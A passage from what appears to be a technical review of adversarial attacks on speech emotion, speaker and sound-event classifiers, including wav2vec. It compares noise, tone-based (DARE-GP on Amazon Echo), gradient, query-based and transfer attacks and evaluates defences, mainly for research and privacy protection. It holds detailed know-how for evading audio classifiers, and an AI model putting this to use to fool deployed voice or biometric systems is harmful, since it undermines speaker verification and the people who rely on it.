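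Background noise affected the classifier much more than it affected the raters. The classifier sorted arousal into low, medium and high, with an average recall of 0.67 on clean speech. Rain or wind at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels lowered this to 0.34, about the same as guessing, and reverberation alone lowered it to 0.31. For valence, recall fell from 0.59 to between 0.17 and 0.18, well below chance, when the noise was as loud as the speech.

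Jaiswal and Mower Provost then simulated an attacker who sees only the predicted label and can make 5, 15 or 25 queries. The attacker used an adapted version of Boundary Attack, starting with a loud sound that changed the prediction and looking for a quieter one that still changed it. An attack counted as successful only if the final noise was more than 10 decibels below the speech. In some tests, the attacker also knew which kinds of noise usually do the most damage.

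| Attacker knows which noises work best | Attacker may change perceived emotion | 5 queries | 15 queries | 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22% | 29% | 39% |
| Yes | No | 32% | 38% | 53% |
| No | Yes | 31% | 36% | 45% |
| Yes | Yes | 34% | 43% | 58% |

The second column follows the paper's text, which says that attacks succeed more often when they can use sounds that change perceived emotion, but the table's caption suggests the opposite. The text is more plausible because more options should help the attacker, although with only five queries a shorter list of effective noises could also help. If the text is right, allowing these sounds raised the success rate by 2 to 9 percentage points, but those extra successes may not be real, since listeners may also hear a different emotion. Even without these sounds, an attacker with 25 queries and some knowledge of noise succeeded on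 about half the clips.

This problem affects a recent proposal to hide emotion with ordinary phone apps. Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, changed the pitch and tempo of recordings and tested them against neural networks and large language models. They report that the changes effectively hid the speaker's emotion. But Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that these kinds of change were the most likely to alter what people hear. The method may therefore suit only people who want to mislead software and don't mind if friends also mishear how they feel.

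### One set of tones for many sentences

*Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack for people who want to use a smart speaker without revealing their emotions. The system, DARE-GP, plays the same three tones over every command. The tones are therefore a universal perturbation, but they must leave the words clear enough for the device to transcribe.

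Each tone has a frequency, a loudness, a starting time and a duration, so the whole perturbation consists of just 12 numbers. Testa and colleagues searched for good values with genetic programming, which works like the genetic attacks described earlier but improves many sets of tones instead of many copies of one clip. In each round, it mixes every set with sample recordings and scores it by how well it fools a surrogate classifier and whether a speech recogniser still transcribes the recordings correctly. To choose each parent, it draws three sets at random and keeps the one with the best score. The score is

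fitness = deception × transcription.

Deception is the average fall in the probability of the correct emotion, plus a bonus of 50 for each clip the surrogate gets wrong. The bonus makes the search favour fooling more clips over making the surrogate more certain of its existing errors. Transcription is between 0 and 1, and drops to 0 if any sample's transcript changes. Without this condition, the search could make the tones loud enough to drown out the speech.

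Testa and colleagues ran 40 generations on RAVDESS, which took about 20 hours, and then ten more on a small part of TESS to adapt the tones to its two speakers. They tested the adapted tones on other TESS sentences and seven classifiers that the search had never used. For comparison, they ran Gao and colleagues' three distortions. The table shows the share of initially correctly classified clips that, once altered, fooled the classifier but were still transcribed correctly by a speech recogniser.

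| Classifier | VTLN | McAdams | Smoothing | DARE-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Flair | 45.5% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| SEA | 23.0% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 67.5% |
| SEC | 33.8% | 7.7% | 6.1% | 68.8% |
| CNN-MAA | 30.2% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 66.8% |
| TDNN | 25.1% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 69.0% |
| ResNet | 32.7% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| wav2vec | 18.7% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 30.4% |

The measure favours DARE-GP, the only one of these attacks that Testa and colleagues optimised to preserve the transcript. Still, the McAdams result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. TESS sentences have four words ("say the word burn"). If each word had a 17.5% chance of a transcription error, about 46% of the sentences would be transcribed correctly. An attack that fooled CNN-MAA on almost 90% of clips should therefore score about 40%, but it scored 4.3%. Either the distortion garbled these recordings far more than Gao and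 colleagues found on IEMOCAP, or it fooled the classifier far less often.

DARE-GP was much less effective on wav2vec, the only pretrained model in the test. In earlier experiments, gradient attacks on pretrained models succeeded almost every time. Knowing the weights may therefore help an attacker more with pretrained models than with small networks, but results from one pretrained classifier aren't enough to establish this.

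Testa and colleagues also tried FGSM and PGD on the features that the classifiers use as input. Both fooled the classifiers on more than 90% of clips. But the speech recogniser couldn't transcribe the clips correctly after the features were converted back to sound, so both attacks scored zero on every classifier. This result is weak evidence about gradient attacks on the waveform, which don't need that conversion.

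The test of "previously unheard" sentences was also fairly easy. All TESS sentences start with the same three words, and the same two actresses recorded both the tuning and the test clips. Tones that Testa and colleagues developed only on RAVDESS didn't work on these speakers, so a household would have to supply labelled recordings of its own speech.

As with STAA-Net, the attack may work partly by shifting the predictions for many clips towards one emotion. ResNet's errors, for example, were heavily skewed towards sadness.

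### Playing the tones to an Amazon Echo

Testa and colleagues then tested the tones on an Amazon Echo and an Echo Dot. One loudspeaker played TESS recordings to represent the user, while another played the tones. The second loudspeaker touched the device, so the tones reached the microphones partly through the device's casing, which made them harder to filter out by direction. The researchers later downloaded the recordings and transcripts from Amazon and ran an emotion classifier on the recordings.

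With the simulated user 0.3 metres away, about 81% of the clips fooled the classifier and were still transcribed correctly. At 1.5 metres the rate was 74% on both devices, and at 2.7 metres it was 71% on the Echo Dot. The word error rate stayed below 2%. These rates are slightly higher than most of those in the digital test, probably in part because Amazon's speech recogniser is less affected by noise than the open-source one. Testa and colleagues had also set aside more of the TESS recordings for tuning.

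The success rate also varied with the user's direction, from 60% to 77% across eight directions at 2.7 metres. At 1.5 metres it averaged 85%, compared with 74% in the distance test, although the recordings were the same. Small differences in the set-up therefore seem to affect the success rate at least as much as a metre or two of distance.

In the last trial, a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, detected the word "Alexa" and started the tones automatically. The tones began 0.15 seconds later on average, and the success rate fell from 76% to 74%. This is close to the live attack that Chang and colleagues had in mind for STAA-Net.

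The trial lacks an important control, because Testa and colleagues don't report how often the classifier was wrong when they played the same clips without the tones. A loudspeaker and a room can cause errors by themselves, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost found with simulated reverberation. Testa and colleagues also don't name the classifier they used for these recordings, and they had no access to any emotion classifier that Amazon might run.

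In a survey of 19 students, 17 found the tones unobtrusive or inaudible, and one found them somewhat distracting. The loudest tones measured 50 decibels in a room with 46 decibels of background noise. The survey didn't cover whether the tones changed the speaker's apparent emotion.

### What loudspeaker tests add and what they leave open

There appears to be no newer loudspeaker trial on emotion recognition, and no published trial of an attack on a company's own emotion classifier. Researchers have continued to run loudspeaker trials on other speech tasks. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested an attack on speech recognition and also played the unaltered speech through a loudspeaker, a control that the Echo trial lacks. Smartphones recorded 100 utterances with and without the attack. The word error rate was 7.45% without the attack and 78.23% with it, so the loudspeaker, room and phones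 can't explain most of the errors.

A loudspeaker test can show whether a perturbation survives the room, the microphone and the device's own processing, and whether it still works when it starts slightly late. A digital test can simulate some of this, but only if the experimenter knows what the device does to the sound. The loudspeaker trial on the Echo was useful because Amazon doesn't let outsiders alter the audio before the device uploads it.

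The experiments on everyday noise, altered voices and tones had no common limit on how much they could change the audio. Latif and colleagues set the noise relative to the existing background, Gao and colleagues set the strength of a distortion, and Testa and colleagues limited the amplitude of each tone. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, three tones would give an energy-based signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 decibels at the quietest allowed amplitude and about 0 at the loudest. Mousavi and colleagues ran their gradient attacks on pretrained models at 30 decibels. At that speech level, the tones would be roughly 5 to 30 times as large in amplitude as the gradient perturbations, yet they fooled wav2vec far less often.

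None of these researchers played a gradient attack through a loudspeaker to an emotion classifier either, though the equipment to do so exists. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes PGD attacks on speaker recognition, played through three loudspeakers and recorded with three kinds of microphone in a soundproof studio. Protopopov (2026) also worked on gradient attacks for playback in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, and notes that people can typically hear such attacks. To compare gradient attacks fairly with DARE-GP, an experimenter would have to play both at the same loudness to the same device, with unaltered speech as a control, and ask listeners which emotion they hear in each recording.

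## Comparisons of attacks in other audio classification tasks

Researchers have compared several kinds of attack on classifiers of speakers and everyday sounds. PGD, which takes many gradient steps, succeeds on almost every clip, while the single-step FGSM fails on between 20% and 69% of them. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool succeed with much smaller changes. Attacks that only query the model do almost as well as white-box attacks when the budget is large. Success rates for transfer attacks range from almost zero to more than 90%.

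Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and tested attacks on small networks or older statistical models, not large pretrained models like wav2vec 2.0. They are still useful for emotion recognition because many emotion classifiers use the same kinds of spectrograms and layers.

### The classifiers and the results

In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) tested attacks on five networks that sort recordings into 41 kinds of sound, such as a telephone or a violin. Classifiers like these can help surveillance systems detect gunfire or explosions. Four of the networks take log-Mel spectrograms as input, and the fifth takes the waveform. The researchers attacked 246 clips with white noise, FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

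*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) describes attacks on a small convolutional network that identifies which of 251 people is speaking. The network's input is a log-Mel spectrogram, but the attacks change the waveform, using gradients backpropagated through the spectrogram computation.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, built a test platform called SpeakerGuard and used it to run four white-box and three black-box attacks on two speaker classifiers. The older classifier summarises each voice as an i-vector, a list of numbers derived from a statistical model of speech, and compares it with the i-vectors of ten enrolled speakers. The other, AudioNet, is a convolutional network for 251 speakers.

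The most recent comparison concerns speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification*, attacked three speaker verification networks. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate when the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. Random guessing gives a rate of 50%.

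The table shows accuracy after each attack, except for sound events, where it shows the share of predictions that stayed the same, and verification, where it shows the equal error rate. A higher equal error rate means a more successful attack.

| Task and classifier | Budget | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner (L2) | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound events, average of five networks (2019) | 20 dB for FGSM and noise, none for the others | 100% | 69% | Not tested | 0.5% | White noise 79%, DeepFool 0.1% |
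| 251 speakers, log-Mel network (2020) | 0.002 | 94% | 25% | 0% | 0% | Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) 2% |
| 10 speakers, i-vectors (2022) | 0.002 | 99.8% | 42.3% | 0% | 6.5% | FAKEBOB 19.8%, SirenAttack 18.7%, Kenansville 8.0% |
| 251 speakers, AudioNet (2022) | 0.002 | 99.1% | 19.6% | 0% | 0% | FAKEBOB 0.4%, SirenAttack 0.4%, Kenansville 0.03% |
| Speaker verification, three networks (2026) | 0.0002, on the power spectrum | 0.01–6.4% error | 41.7–43.2% error | 40.1–43.5% error | Not tested | BIM 42.1–42.4% error |

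The budget of 0.002 is an L-infinity limit on the waveform. It doesn't apply to the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner or to Kenansville, neither of which had a fixed limit on the largest change.

Two further experiments on environmental sounds are less useful for ranking attacks. Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, ran five white-box attacks and one black-box attack on six image-style networks, but they raised each attack's budget until it passed the same success threshold. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) describes DeepFool as faster and more destructive than BIM in practice, but that experiment also set no common limit on perturbation size, so it doesn't show which attack is stronger at an equal budget.

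### One gradient step or many

PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on all three speaker-identification classifiers, while FGSM with the same budget left it between 20% and 42%. In SpeakerGuard, PGD reached 0% in ten steps. Guessing among 251 speakers would be right only 0.4% of the time, so the clips still classified correctly after FGSM must have contained usable information about the speaker. A similar accuracy on a task with five emotions could be the result of guessing.

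Oddly, accuracy under FGSM on the log-Mel speaker network rose at first as the perturbation budget grew, then levelled off. The same thing happened when Facchinetti and colleagues attacked their English emotion classifier, so FGSM's tendency to overshoot isn't limited to emotion recognition. Overshooting may also explain FGSM's weak result on sound events, where it changed 31% of predictions and white noise at the same level changed 21%.

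The newest comparison, by Park and Kim, seems to contradict this pattern. It found almost the same error rates for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and PGD did slightly worse than FGSM on two of the three networks. However, all the error rates were close to the 50% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for a stronger attack to stand out. BIM's perturbations were also about half as large in amplitude as FGSM's, with an SNR of about 34 decibels compared with 28.

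BIM's settings probably account for much of this. FGSM always uses the whole perturbation budget, but each of BIM's 20 steps was one-twentieth of the budget, so a value reached the limit only if it moved in the same direction at every step.

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four networks that remove background noise from speech, a task that involves no classification. Multi-step PGD again outperformed single-step FGSM.

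In the emotion experiment, BIM never brought accuracy to zero. The speaker results make it more likely that the remaining 6 to 8% came from how the attacks changed clips that the classifier had already misclassified. In SpeakerGuard, the attacks moved each clip away from its true label, which would not normally correct a mistake. The speaker classifiers also made few mistakes before the attacks.

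### How small the change can be

Chen and colleagues measured an SNR of 53 decibels for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner on the i-vector classifier, compared with about 31 for PGD with 100 steps. The PGD perturbations were therefore about 12 times as large in amplitude. On the log-Mel speaker network, the SNR was about 75 decibels for Carlini-Wagner and 30 for PGD, so the PGD perturbations were almost 180 times as large.

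However, PGD doesn't minimize its perturbation. It keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, and in SpeakerGuard this pushed its examples much further past the decision boundary than misclassification required. Carlini-Wagner can do the same if the attacker raises its confidence setting, κ. Raising κ from 0 to 50 lowered its SNR from 53 to 30 decibels, about the same as PGD's. Much of the difference in perturbation size therefore comes from how far past the boundary each attack goes.

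Before testing, Chen and colleagues saved every clip in the usual 16-bit format, which rounds each sample to one of 65,536 levels. Carlini-Wagner reduced accuracy to 6.5% at κ = 0, where the attack stops at the decision boundary, and to zero at κ = 2, with only a slightly larger perturbation. Rounding had probably pushed some of the weakest examples at κ = 0 back across the boundary.

A perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 75 decibels would be even more fragile, because rounding speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 to 16 bits adds about as much error. The attack on the log-Mel speaker network may therefore have needed more precision than an ordinary sound file has.

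In sound event classification, Carlini-Wagner appears to need smaller changes to the audio than DeepFool, but the published averages are unreliable. Subramanian and colleagues report averages of 41.8 decibels for DeepFool and 46.2 for Carlini-Wagner, while their figures for the individual networks average 50.0 and 51.1, respectively. The published DeepFool average is actually the figure for the one network that takes raw audio. On the four spectrogram networks, the two attacks differed by only 0.4 decibels on average.

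Their targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks have even stranger SNRs, from 93 to 109 decibels. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so it shouldn't need a perturbation hundreds of times smaller. If the researchers accidentally doubled the decibels, for instance by multiplying the logarithm of an energy ratio by 20 instead of 10, the true range would be about 47 to 55, close to the untargeted results.

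DeepFool's perturbations are small here but very large in the emotion experiment, where the attack may have received probabilities instead of raw scores. The sound-event experiment partly tests this explanation, because two of the five networks had no single set of raw scores and Subramanian and colleagues used their averaged probabilities.

On those two networks, DeepFool seemed to overshoot a little. It left the new label with a probability of about 0.5 and the original with 0.31 to 0.36, while on the other three networks the two labels had nearly equal probabilities. But the perturbations stayed small, at 55 decibels on one network and 42 on the other. Probabilities alone therefore don't produce a huge overshoot. The emotion classifier would also have had to be extremely confident, and its very high losses under BIM suggest that it was.

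### FAKEBOB and other query attacks

*Who is Real Bob?* (2019) introduced FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that uses only the model's scores. The attack combines two methods explained earlier, gradient estimation from random directions and BIM. For each BIM step, it adds and subtracts each of 25 random noise patterns, which takes 50 queries.

A three-second clip has 48,000 samples, so 25 random directions give a very poor estimate of the gradient. By the earlier calculation, a step along this estimate would lower the loss only about 2% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. FAKEBOB nevertheless made classifiers choose a specified speaker out of five in 99% of attempts. It needed an average of 6,200 queries per clip against an i-vector system and 2,000 against a simpler statistical one. The SNR was about 30 decibels.

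The large perturbation budget helps explain why FAKEBOB's crude estimate is enough. The Carlini-Wagner attack can make the i-vector classifier fail at 53 decibels, and FAKEBOB was allowed perturbations about 12 times as large. Much of FAKEBOB's perturbation can therefore be in useless directions, as long as a small part is in the right one. With a much smaller budget, FAKEBOB should fall further behind white-box attacks.

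Chen and colleagues found that FAKEBOB reduced the i-vector classifier's accuracy to 19.8%, while PGD reduced it to zero at nearly the same SNR. They stopped FAKEBOB after 200 steps, or 10,000 queries. The original FAKEBOB experiment allowed up to 1,000 steps and used an average of 124 against i-vectors, so the lower limit probably stopped some attacks that would have succeeded.

FAKEBOB reduced AudioNet's accuracy to 0.4%. It used 300 queries per step for this model instead of 50, which gives a better estimate of the gradient. But the extra queries can't fully explain the result, because SirenAttack improved just as much without any stated change to its settings. SirenAttack uses a particle swarm, a set of candidate clips that move towards the best ones found so far. AudioNet may be easier to fool, or its longer test clips, which averaged 12 seconds instead of 4, may give an attacker more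 samples to modify.

Both score-based attacks also did more damage than FGSM on both classifiers, but neither beat PGD on either one. A black-box attack with thousands of queries can therefore beat a single-step white-box attack, even with the same limit on each sample.

The Kenansville attack uses only the predicted label. It removes components of the speech and checks whether the label has changed, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds of this. The attack reduced accuracy to 8% on i-vectors and almost zero on AudioNet, but its signal-to-noise ratio was 8.7 decibels, which means the change had more than a third of the amplitude of the speech. Like the voice distortions that Gao and colleagues used on emotion classifiers, it takes little computation but is likely to be obvious to a listener.

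The emotion experiment's two black-box attacks, Boundary Attack and PixelAttack, do not estimate a gradient from scores as FAKEBOB does. The speaker recognition results suggest that an attack like FAKEBOB would do much better than PixelAttack, and perhaps approach BIM, if the service returned precise scores and allowed several thousand queries per clip. Huynh and colleagues describe a genetic attack on single spoken words that also used scores, and its results suggest the same.

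### Why the transfer results disagree

*A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) claims that attacks can transfer between almost all models. The same year, Subramanian and colleagues found very little transfer between five networks that classify sound events. At most 10% of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples made for one network succeeded on another, and almost none transferred to or from the network that takes raw audio.

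Attacks transferred far more successfully between speaker recognition models. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* reports a test with the small log-Mel network, which labelled 98% of clips correctly before the attack, and a much larger network, which labelled 87% correctly. PGD examples made on the larger network reduced the smaller one's accuracy to 8%, so at least 92% of its correct answers became wrong. Examples made on the smaller network reduced the larger one's accuracy to 36%, so at least 59% of its correct answers became wrong.

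The size of the perturbations probably explains most of this disagreement. The speaker attacks had an SNR of about 30 decibels and continued well past the decision boundary, while the sound-event attacks had an SNR of about 50 decibels and stopped soon after crossing it. Another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so an example that barely fools the surrogate is unlikely to fool the victim.

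FAKEBOB provides more direct evidence for this explanation. *Who is Real Bob?* reports that in one transfer between two i-vector systems, the success rate rose with the required confidence κ, reaching 100% at κ = 4.5. The budget stayed at 0.05, 25 times the 0.002 used when attacking a model directly.

Even with this large budget, transfer depended on how similar the systems were. Perturbations computed on one i-vector system always fooled five others that differed in a single setting, but they fooled the simpler statistical system only 5% of the time. The success rate in the opposite direction was 62%, so the choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack.

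The researchers also tested whether the attack transferred to Microsoft Azure's commercial speaker recognition service. Of 100 altered clips, 26 passed as the chosen speaker and 41 passed as some enrolled speaker, at an SNR of only 6.8 decibels. A second Azure service, which verifies a single speaker, rejected 190 of 200 altered clips as too noisy. If a service screens for noise, a loud perturbation may fail before it reaches the classifier.

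The large perturbations also worked when played through a loudspeaker. They fooled an i-vector system every time at a distance of one metre, but the success rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. Unlike the trial of emotion-hiding tones on an Amazon Echo, this one included unaltered speech. At eight metres the system wrongly rejected 32% of unaltered clips, so distance was causing errors even without an attack. In a separate listening test, listeners reported noise in 85% of responses to adversarial examples that could survive playback.

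The emotion results fit this pattern fairly well, since Chang and colleagues used the same limit of 0.05 per sample on DEMoS and PGD transferred to some extent. Their cap on the number of changed samples is a more likely cause of the limited transfer than their own explanation, that iterated attacks fit one model too closely. The speaker experiment gives that explanation less support, because PGD transferred better than FGSM in both directions.

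Transfer can also fail completely. Schwarzer and colleagues limited their perturbations to sounds that loud speech should mask, and examples computed on one denoising network didn't work on another. Attackers may have to choose between perturbations that transfer and perturbations that listeners can't hear.

### What should hold for emotion classifiers

Speaker recognition is a better guide to emotion recognition than sound event classification is, because a gunshot or a drum beat can be over in a fraction of a second, while the cues to a speaker's identity and emotion are spread over the utterance. This difference affects where an attacker can usefully put the perturbation. In one example, the Carlini-Wagner attack added noise to the silence after a glockenspiel note. An emotion classifier that trims silence might remove such noise before it had any effect.

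The advantage of many gradient steps over one should carry over from speaker recognition to emotion recognition, because it depends on the curvature of the loss through the network and the spectrogram step, both of which the tasks share. Mousavi and colleagues' iterative attacks on emotion classifiers came close to PGD's result on speaker recognition at about the same perturbation level, even though they targeted large pretrained models, which the speaker recognition comparisons don't cover.

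It is less clear whether emotion classifiers will fail at equally small perturbations. An untargeted attack on a 251-speaker classifier can cross any of 250 boundaries, one of which is likely to be close, while an attack on a four-emotion classifier has only three to cross. But emotion classifiers are often less certain of their answers, which brings the nearest boundary closer. FAKEBOB's success with five speakers also shows that having few labels doesn't protect a classifier.

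The ranking of attacks carries over to speech emotion recognition better than their success rates do. Chen and colleagues calculate the success rate as 100% minus the accuracy under attack. This is reasonable when the classifier starts at 99% accuracy, but misleading for emotion classifiers, because they make many more mistakes before the attack and the formula counts those as successes.

Adding faint noise to a recording doesn't change who spoke, so the speaker label stays correct even if listeners are unsure. An emotion label, however, may need to change. In FAKEBOB's listening test, people judged an altered clip and a normal one to be from the same speaker 54.6% of the time, against 53.7% for two unaltered clips of one speaker, but the researchers still knew who had spoken.

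It is also unclear whether similar classes are easier to confuse. FAKEBOB needed about 4,600 queries to imitate a speaker of the same sex on the i-vector system and 7,300 to imitate one of the opposite sex. In sound event classification, however, making a classifier mistake a cello for a violin took at least as much change to the audio as making it mistake a cello for a drum. If emotions follow the pattern found for speakers, attackers should find it easier to make a classifier mistake anger for another agitated emotion than for sadness.

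Results from speech-to-text are the hardest to apply to emotion recognition. A transcriber outputs a sequence of words, and a targeted attacker usually wants every word of a chosen sentence. Researchers often measure the damage by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. An attack that gets only half the target sentence right fails as a targeted attack, even if it makes the transcript useless. An emotion classifier returns a single label, so an untargeted attack only has to change that label.

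## Defence experiments and what they show about the attacks

Most researchers who defend an emotion classifier test it only against the attack they used to train it. A defended classifier can keep a recall of about 90% under an attack that cuts an undefended classifier's recall to between 10% and 20%. The benefit against attacks not used in training is usually smaller or unknown.

### Training on attacked clips

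Adversarial training means attacking clips during training and teaching the model to label them correctly anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over θ of the average of [max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training, which lowers the loss that remains. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large neural network, so developers use an attack such as FGSM or PGD in its place. If that attack misses the worst perturbations, the training misses them too.

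Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, trained three convolutional networks on DEMoS spectrograms in this way, using FGSM. Their standard version gives the original clip x and the attacked clip x′ equal weight:

loss = 0.5 · J(x) + 0.5 · J(x′).

The similarity-based version adds a third term:

loss = 0.4 · J(x) + 0.4 · J(x′) + 0.2 · ‖v − v′‖₂.

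Here v and v′ are the features that the network's last layer computes from the two clips. The extra term penalises any change that the attack causes in these features, even if the label stays correct.

The table shows unweighted average recall on the test clips, without an attack and under FGSM. The undefended networks' recall was just over 80% without an attack and fell under FGSM as ε grew.

| Training | ε | CNN-4 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
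|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | – | 83.6% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 0.02 | 85.6%, then 80.0% | 81.7%, then 77.4% | 84.7%, then 80.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 0.06 | 86.9%, then 67.1% | 83.9%, then 67.2% | 87.8%, then 77.0% |
| Standard adversarial | 0.10 | 88.0%, then 57.0% | 84.5%, then 67.8% | 87.0%, then 71.6% |
| Similarity-based | 0.02 | 79.7%, then 78.4% | 79.8%, then 77.1% | 82.3%, then 82.1% |
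| Similarity-based | 0.06 | 82.4%, then 73.1% | 78.8%, then 72.8% | 83.9%, then 81.5% |
| Similarity-based | 0.10 | 75.2%, then 58.5% | 73.4%, then 49.8% | 83.3%, then 76.9% |

Ren and colleagues tried five values of ε on each network. Standard adversarial training raised recall on unaltered clips in all 15 cases, so the attacked clips were also useful as training data. Adding random noise to the training clips instead didn't help, giving a recall of 83.3%, compared with 86.7% for the adversarial setting that did best on the development clips. Similarity-based training did better than standard adversarial training under attack in 11 of the 15 cases but had lower recall on unaltered clips in all 15.

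Each network apparently faced FGSM at the same ε as in training, so the results don't show how well the defence works against larger perturbations or iterative attacks. A network trained on a single-step attack can also learn a loss surface that curves near each clip, so that the gradient no longer points toward a perturbation that would fool it. FGSM would then fail even where an attack with several steps succeeds.

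### Three attacks on a shared model

In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. This keeps the recordings private, but an attacker who obtains the finished model can still compute its gradients. *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chang, Laridi and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds two defences to a federated model trained on DEMoS.

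Chang and colleagues tested two defences. The first was adversarial training, with a separate model for each of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. They tested each model only on the attack it was trained against. The second was randomisation, which slightly enlarges each spectrogram by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size before classification. The table shows recall under attack.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
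|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Randomisation | 47.9% | 41.6% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training | 89.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 89.2% | 72.3% |

Without an attack, recall was 94.1% for the undefended model and 95% to 96% for the adversarially trained ones. These figures are high partly because every speaker appears in both the training and the test set.

Adversarial training seems useless against DeepFool, but it may have worked. Chang and colleagues attribute the apparent failure to DeepFool's perturbations fitting one model too closely, but they computed new perturbations for each defended model, so a close fit should not have hindered the attack or the defence. A simpler explanation is that DeepFool has no limit on the size of its perturbations, so a better defence forces it to make larger changes without necessarily lowering its success rate. Only the size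 of the perturbations could show whether this happened, and Chang and colleagues don't report it.

DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, which helps to explain the effect of randomisation. The attacks were computed before the spectrogram was resized, so this is a kind of transfer test, and a slight change in the grid can push a DeepFool clip back across the boundary. PGD and FGSM use their whole budget and usually go further past it. DeepFool was therefore the most damaging of the three attacks on the undefended model but the least damaging after resizing. An attacker could respond by making DeepFool overshoot by more than its usual 2%.

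### A defence that trains on no attack

Data augmentation makes the training clips more varied without using adversarial examples. In *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020) sped clips up or slowed them down by 10% and combined this with mixup, which blends two spectrograms and their labels. For instance, a blend of 70% of a happy clip and 30% of a sad one gets the label "70% happy, 30% sad".

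The next experiment used FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.08 against four classifiers of IEMOCAP speech. Augmentation raised recall by 8 to 9 percentage points under FGSM and by 5 to 6 under BIM, so it weakened BIM, the iterative attack, less than FGSM. This is a fairer comparison of the two attacks because the defence used neither in training.

The gap may still be too small, possibly because BIM took too few steps. Even without augmentation, BIM left recall at 27% to 33%, which is above the 25% expected from guessing and only 2 to 4 points lower than under FGSM.

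### Cleaning the recording first

In the oldest defence experiment on emotion classifiers, from 2018, Latif and colleagues compared three ways of protecting their classifier against café, meeting and station noise. Training on noisy clips cut the error rate substantially, and larger shares of noisy clips cut it further. Training with random noise helped less, lowering the error rate by 3 to 5 points on FAU-AIBO and 6 to 11 on IEMOCAP.

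Their third method was a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator learns to remove the noise from a clip's acoustic features, while the other network learns to tell the cleaned features from those of a clean clip. After training, the generator cleans each clip's features before classification. With this defence, the error rate was 35% to 38% on FAU-AIBO and 46% to 49% on IEMOCAP, within 7 points of the rates without noise. But the classifier had only two labels, so on IEMOCAP it was still barely better than guessing.

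The generator had also trained on the same three types of noise. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that both this method and adversarial training require knowledge of the attack. They didn't try a gradient attack on the generator and classifier together, although both are neural networks, so an attacker with the weights could compute gradients through them.

Newer cleaning methods exist for other speech tasks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes AudioPure, which restores attacked audio before speech recognition. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in stages. The survey also covers simpler treatments, such as compression and smoothing, and detectors that compare the transcripts of several recognisers.

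### How a defence can hide the gradient

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier harder to fool. For example, a defence for the earlier classifier, which has three features and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, might round each feature to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the clip unchanged, which would make the classifier appear completely robust.

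An attacker can get round this by computing the gradient on a copy of the model without the rounding step. For a happy clip with a score of 0.7, moving every feature by 0.3 in the direction given by FGSM lowers the score by 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05, which flips the label with or without the rounding. Boundary Attack could also succeed, because it uses only the labels.

Randomness can hide the gradient too, since each run gives a different one. Chang and colleagues avoided denoising defences partly because they can hide gradients, but didn't check whether their own randomisation did the same. Their settings allow only 14 spectrogram sizes and at most 175 versions of a clip, counting every padding position. An attacker could average the gradient over all of these versions and look for a perturbation that works on most of them.

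An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a generator that cleans the audio, it computes gradients through the generator. Against adversarial training, it may need only more steps, several starting points or a different loss. Researchers should test a defence against adaptive, label-only and transfer attacks, because each may succeed where another fails. If PGD fails but a transfer attack succeeds within the same budget, the defence has probably hidden the gradient. If all of these attacks fail, the evidence that the defence is robust is much stronger.

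### An interpretable model for music

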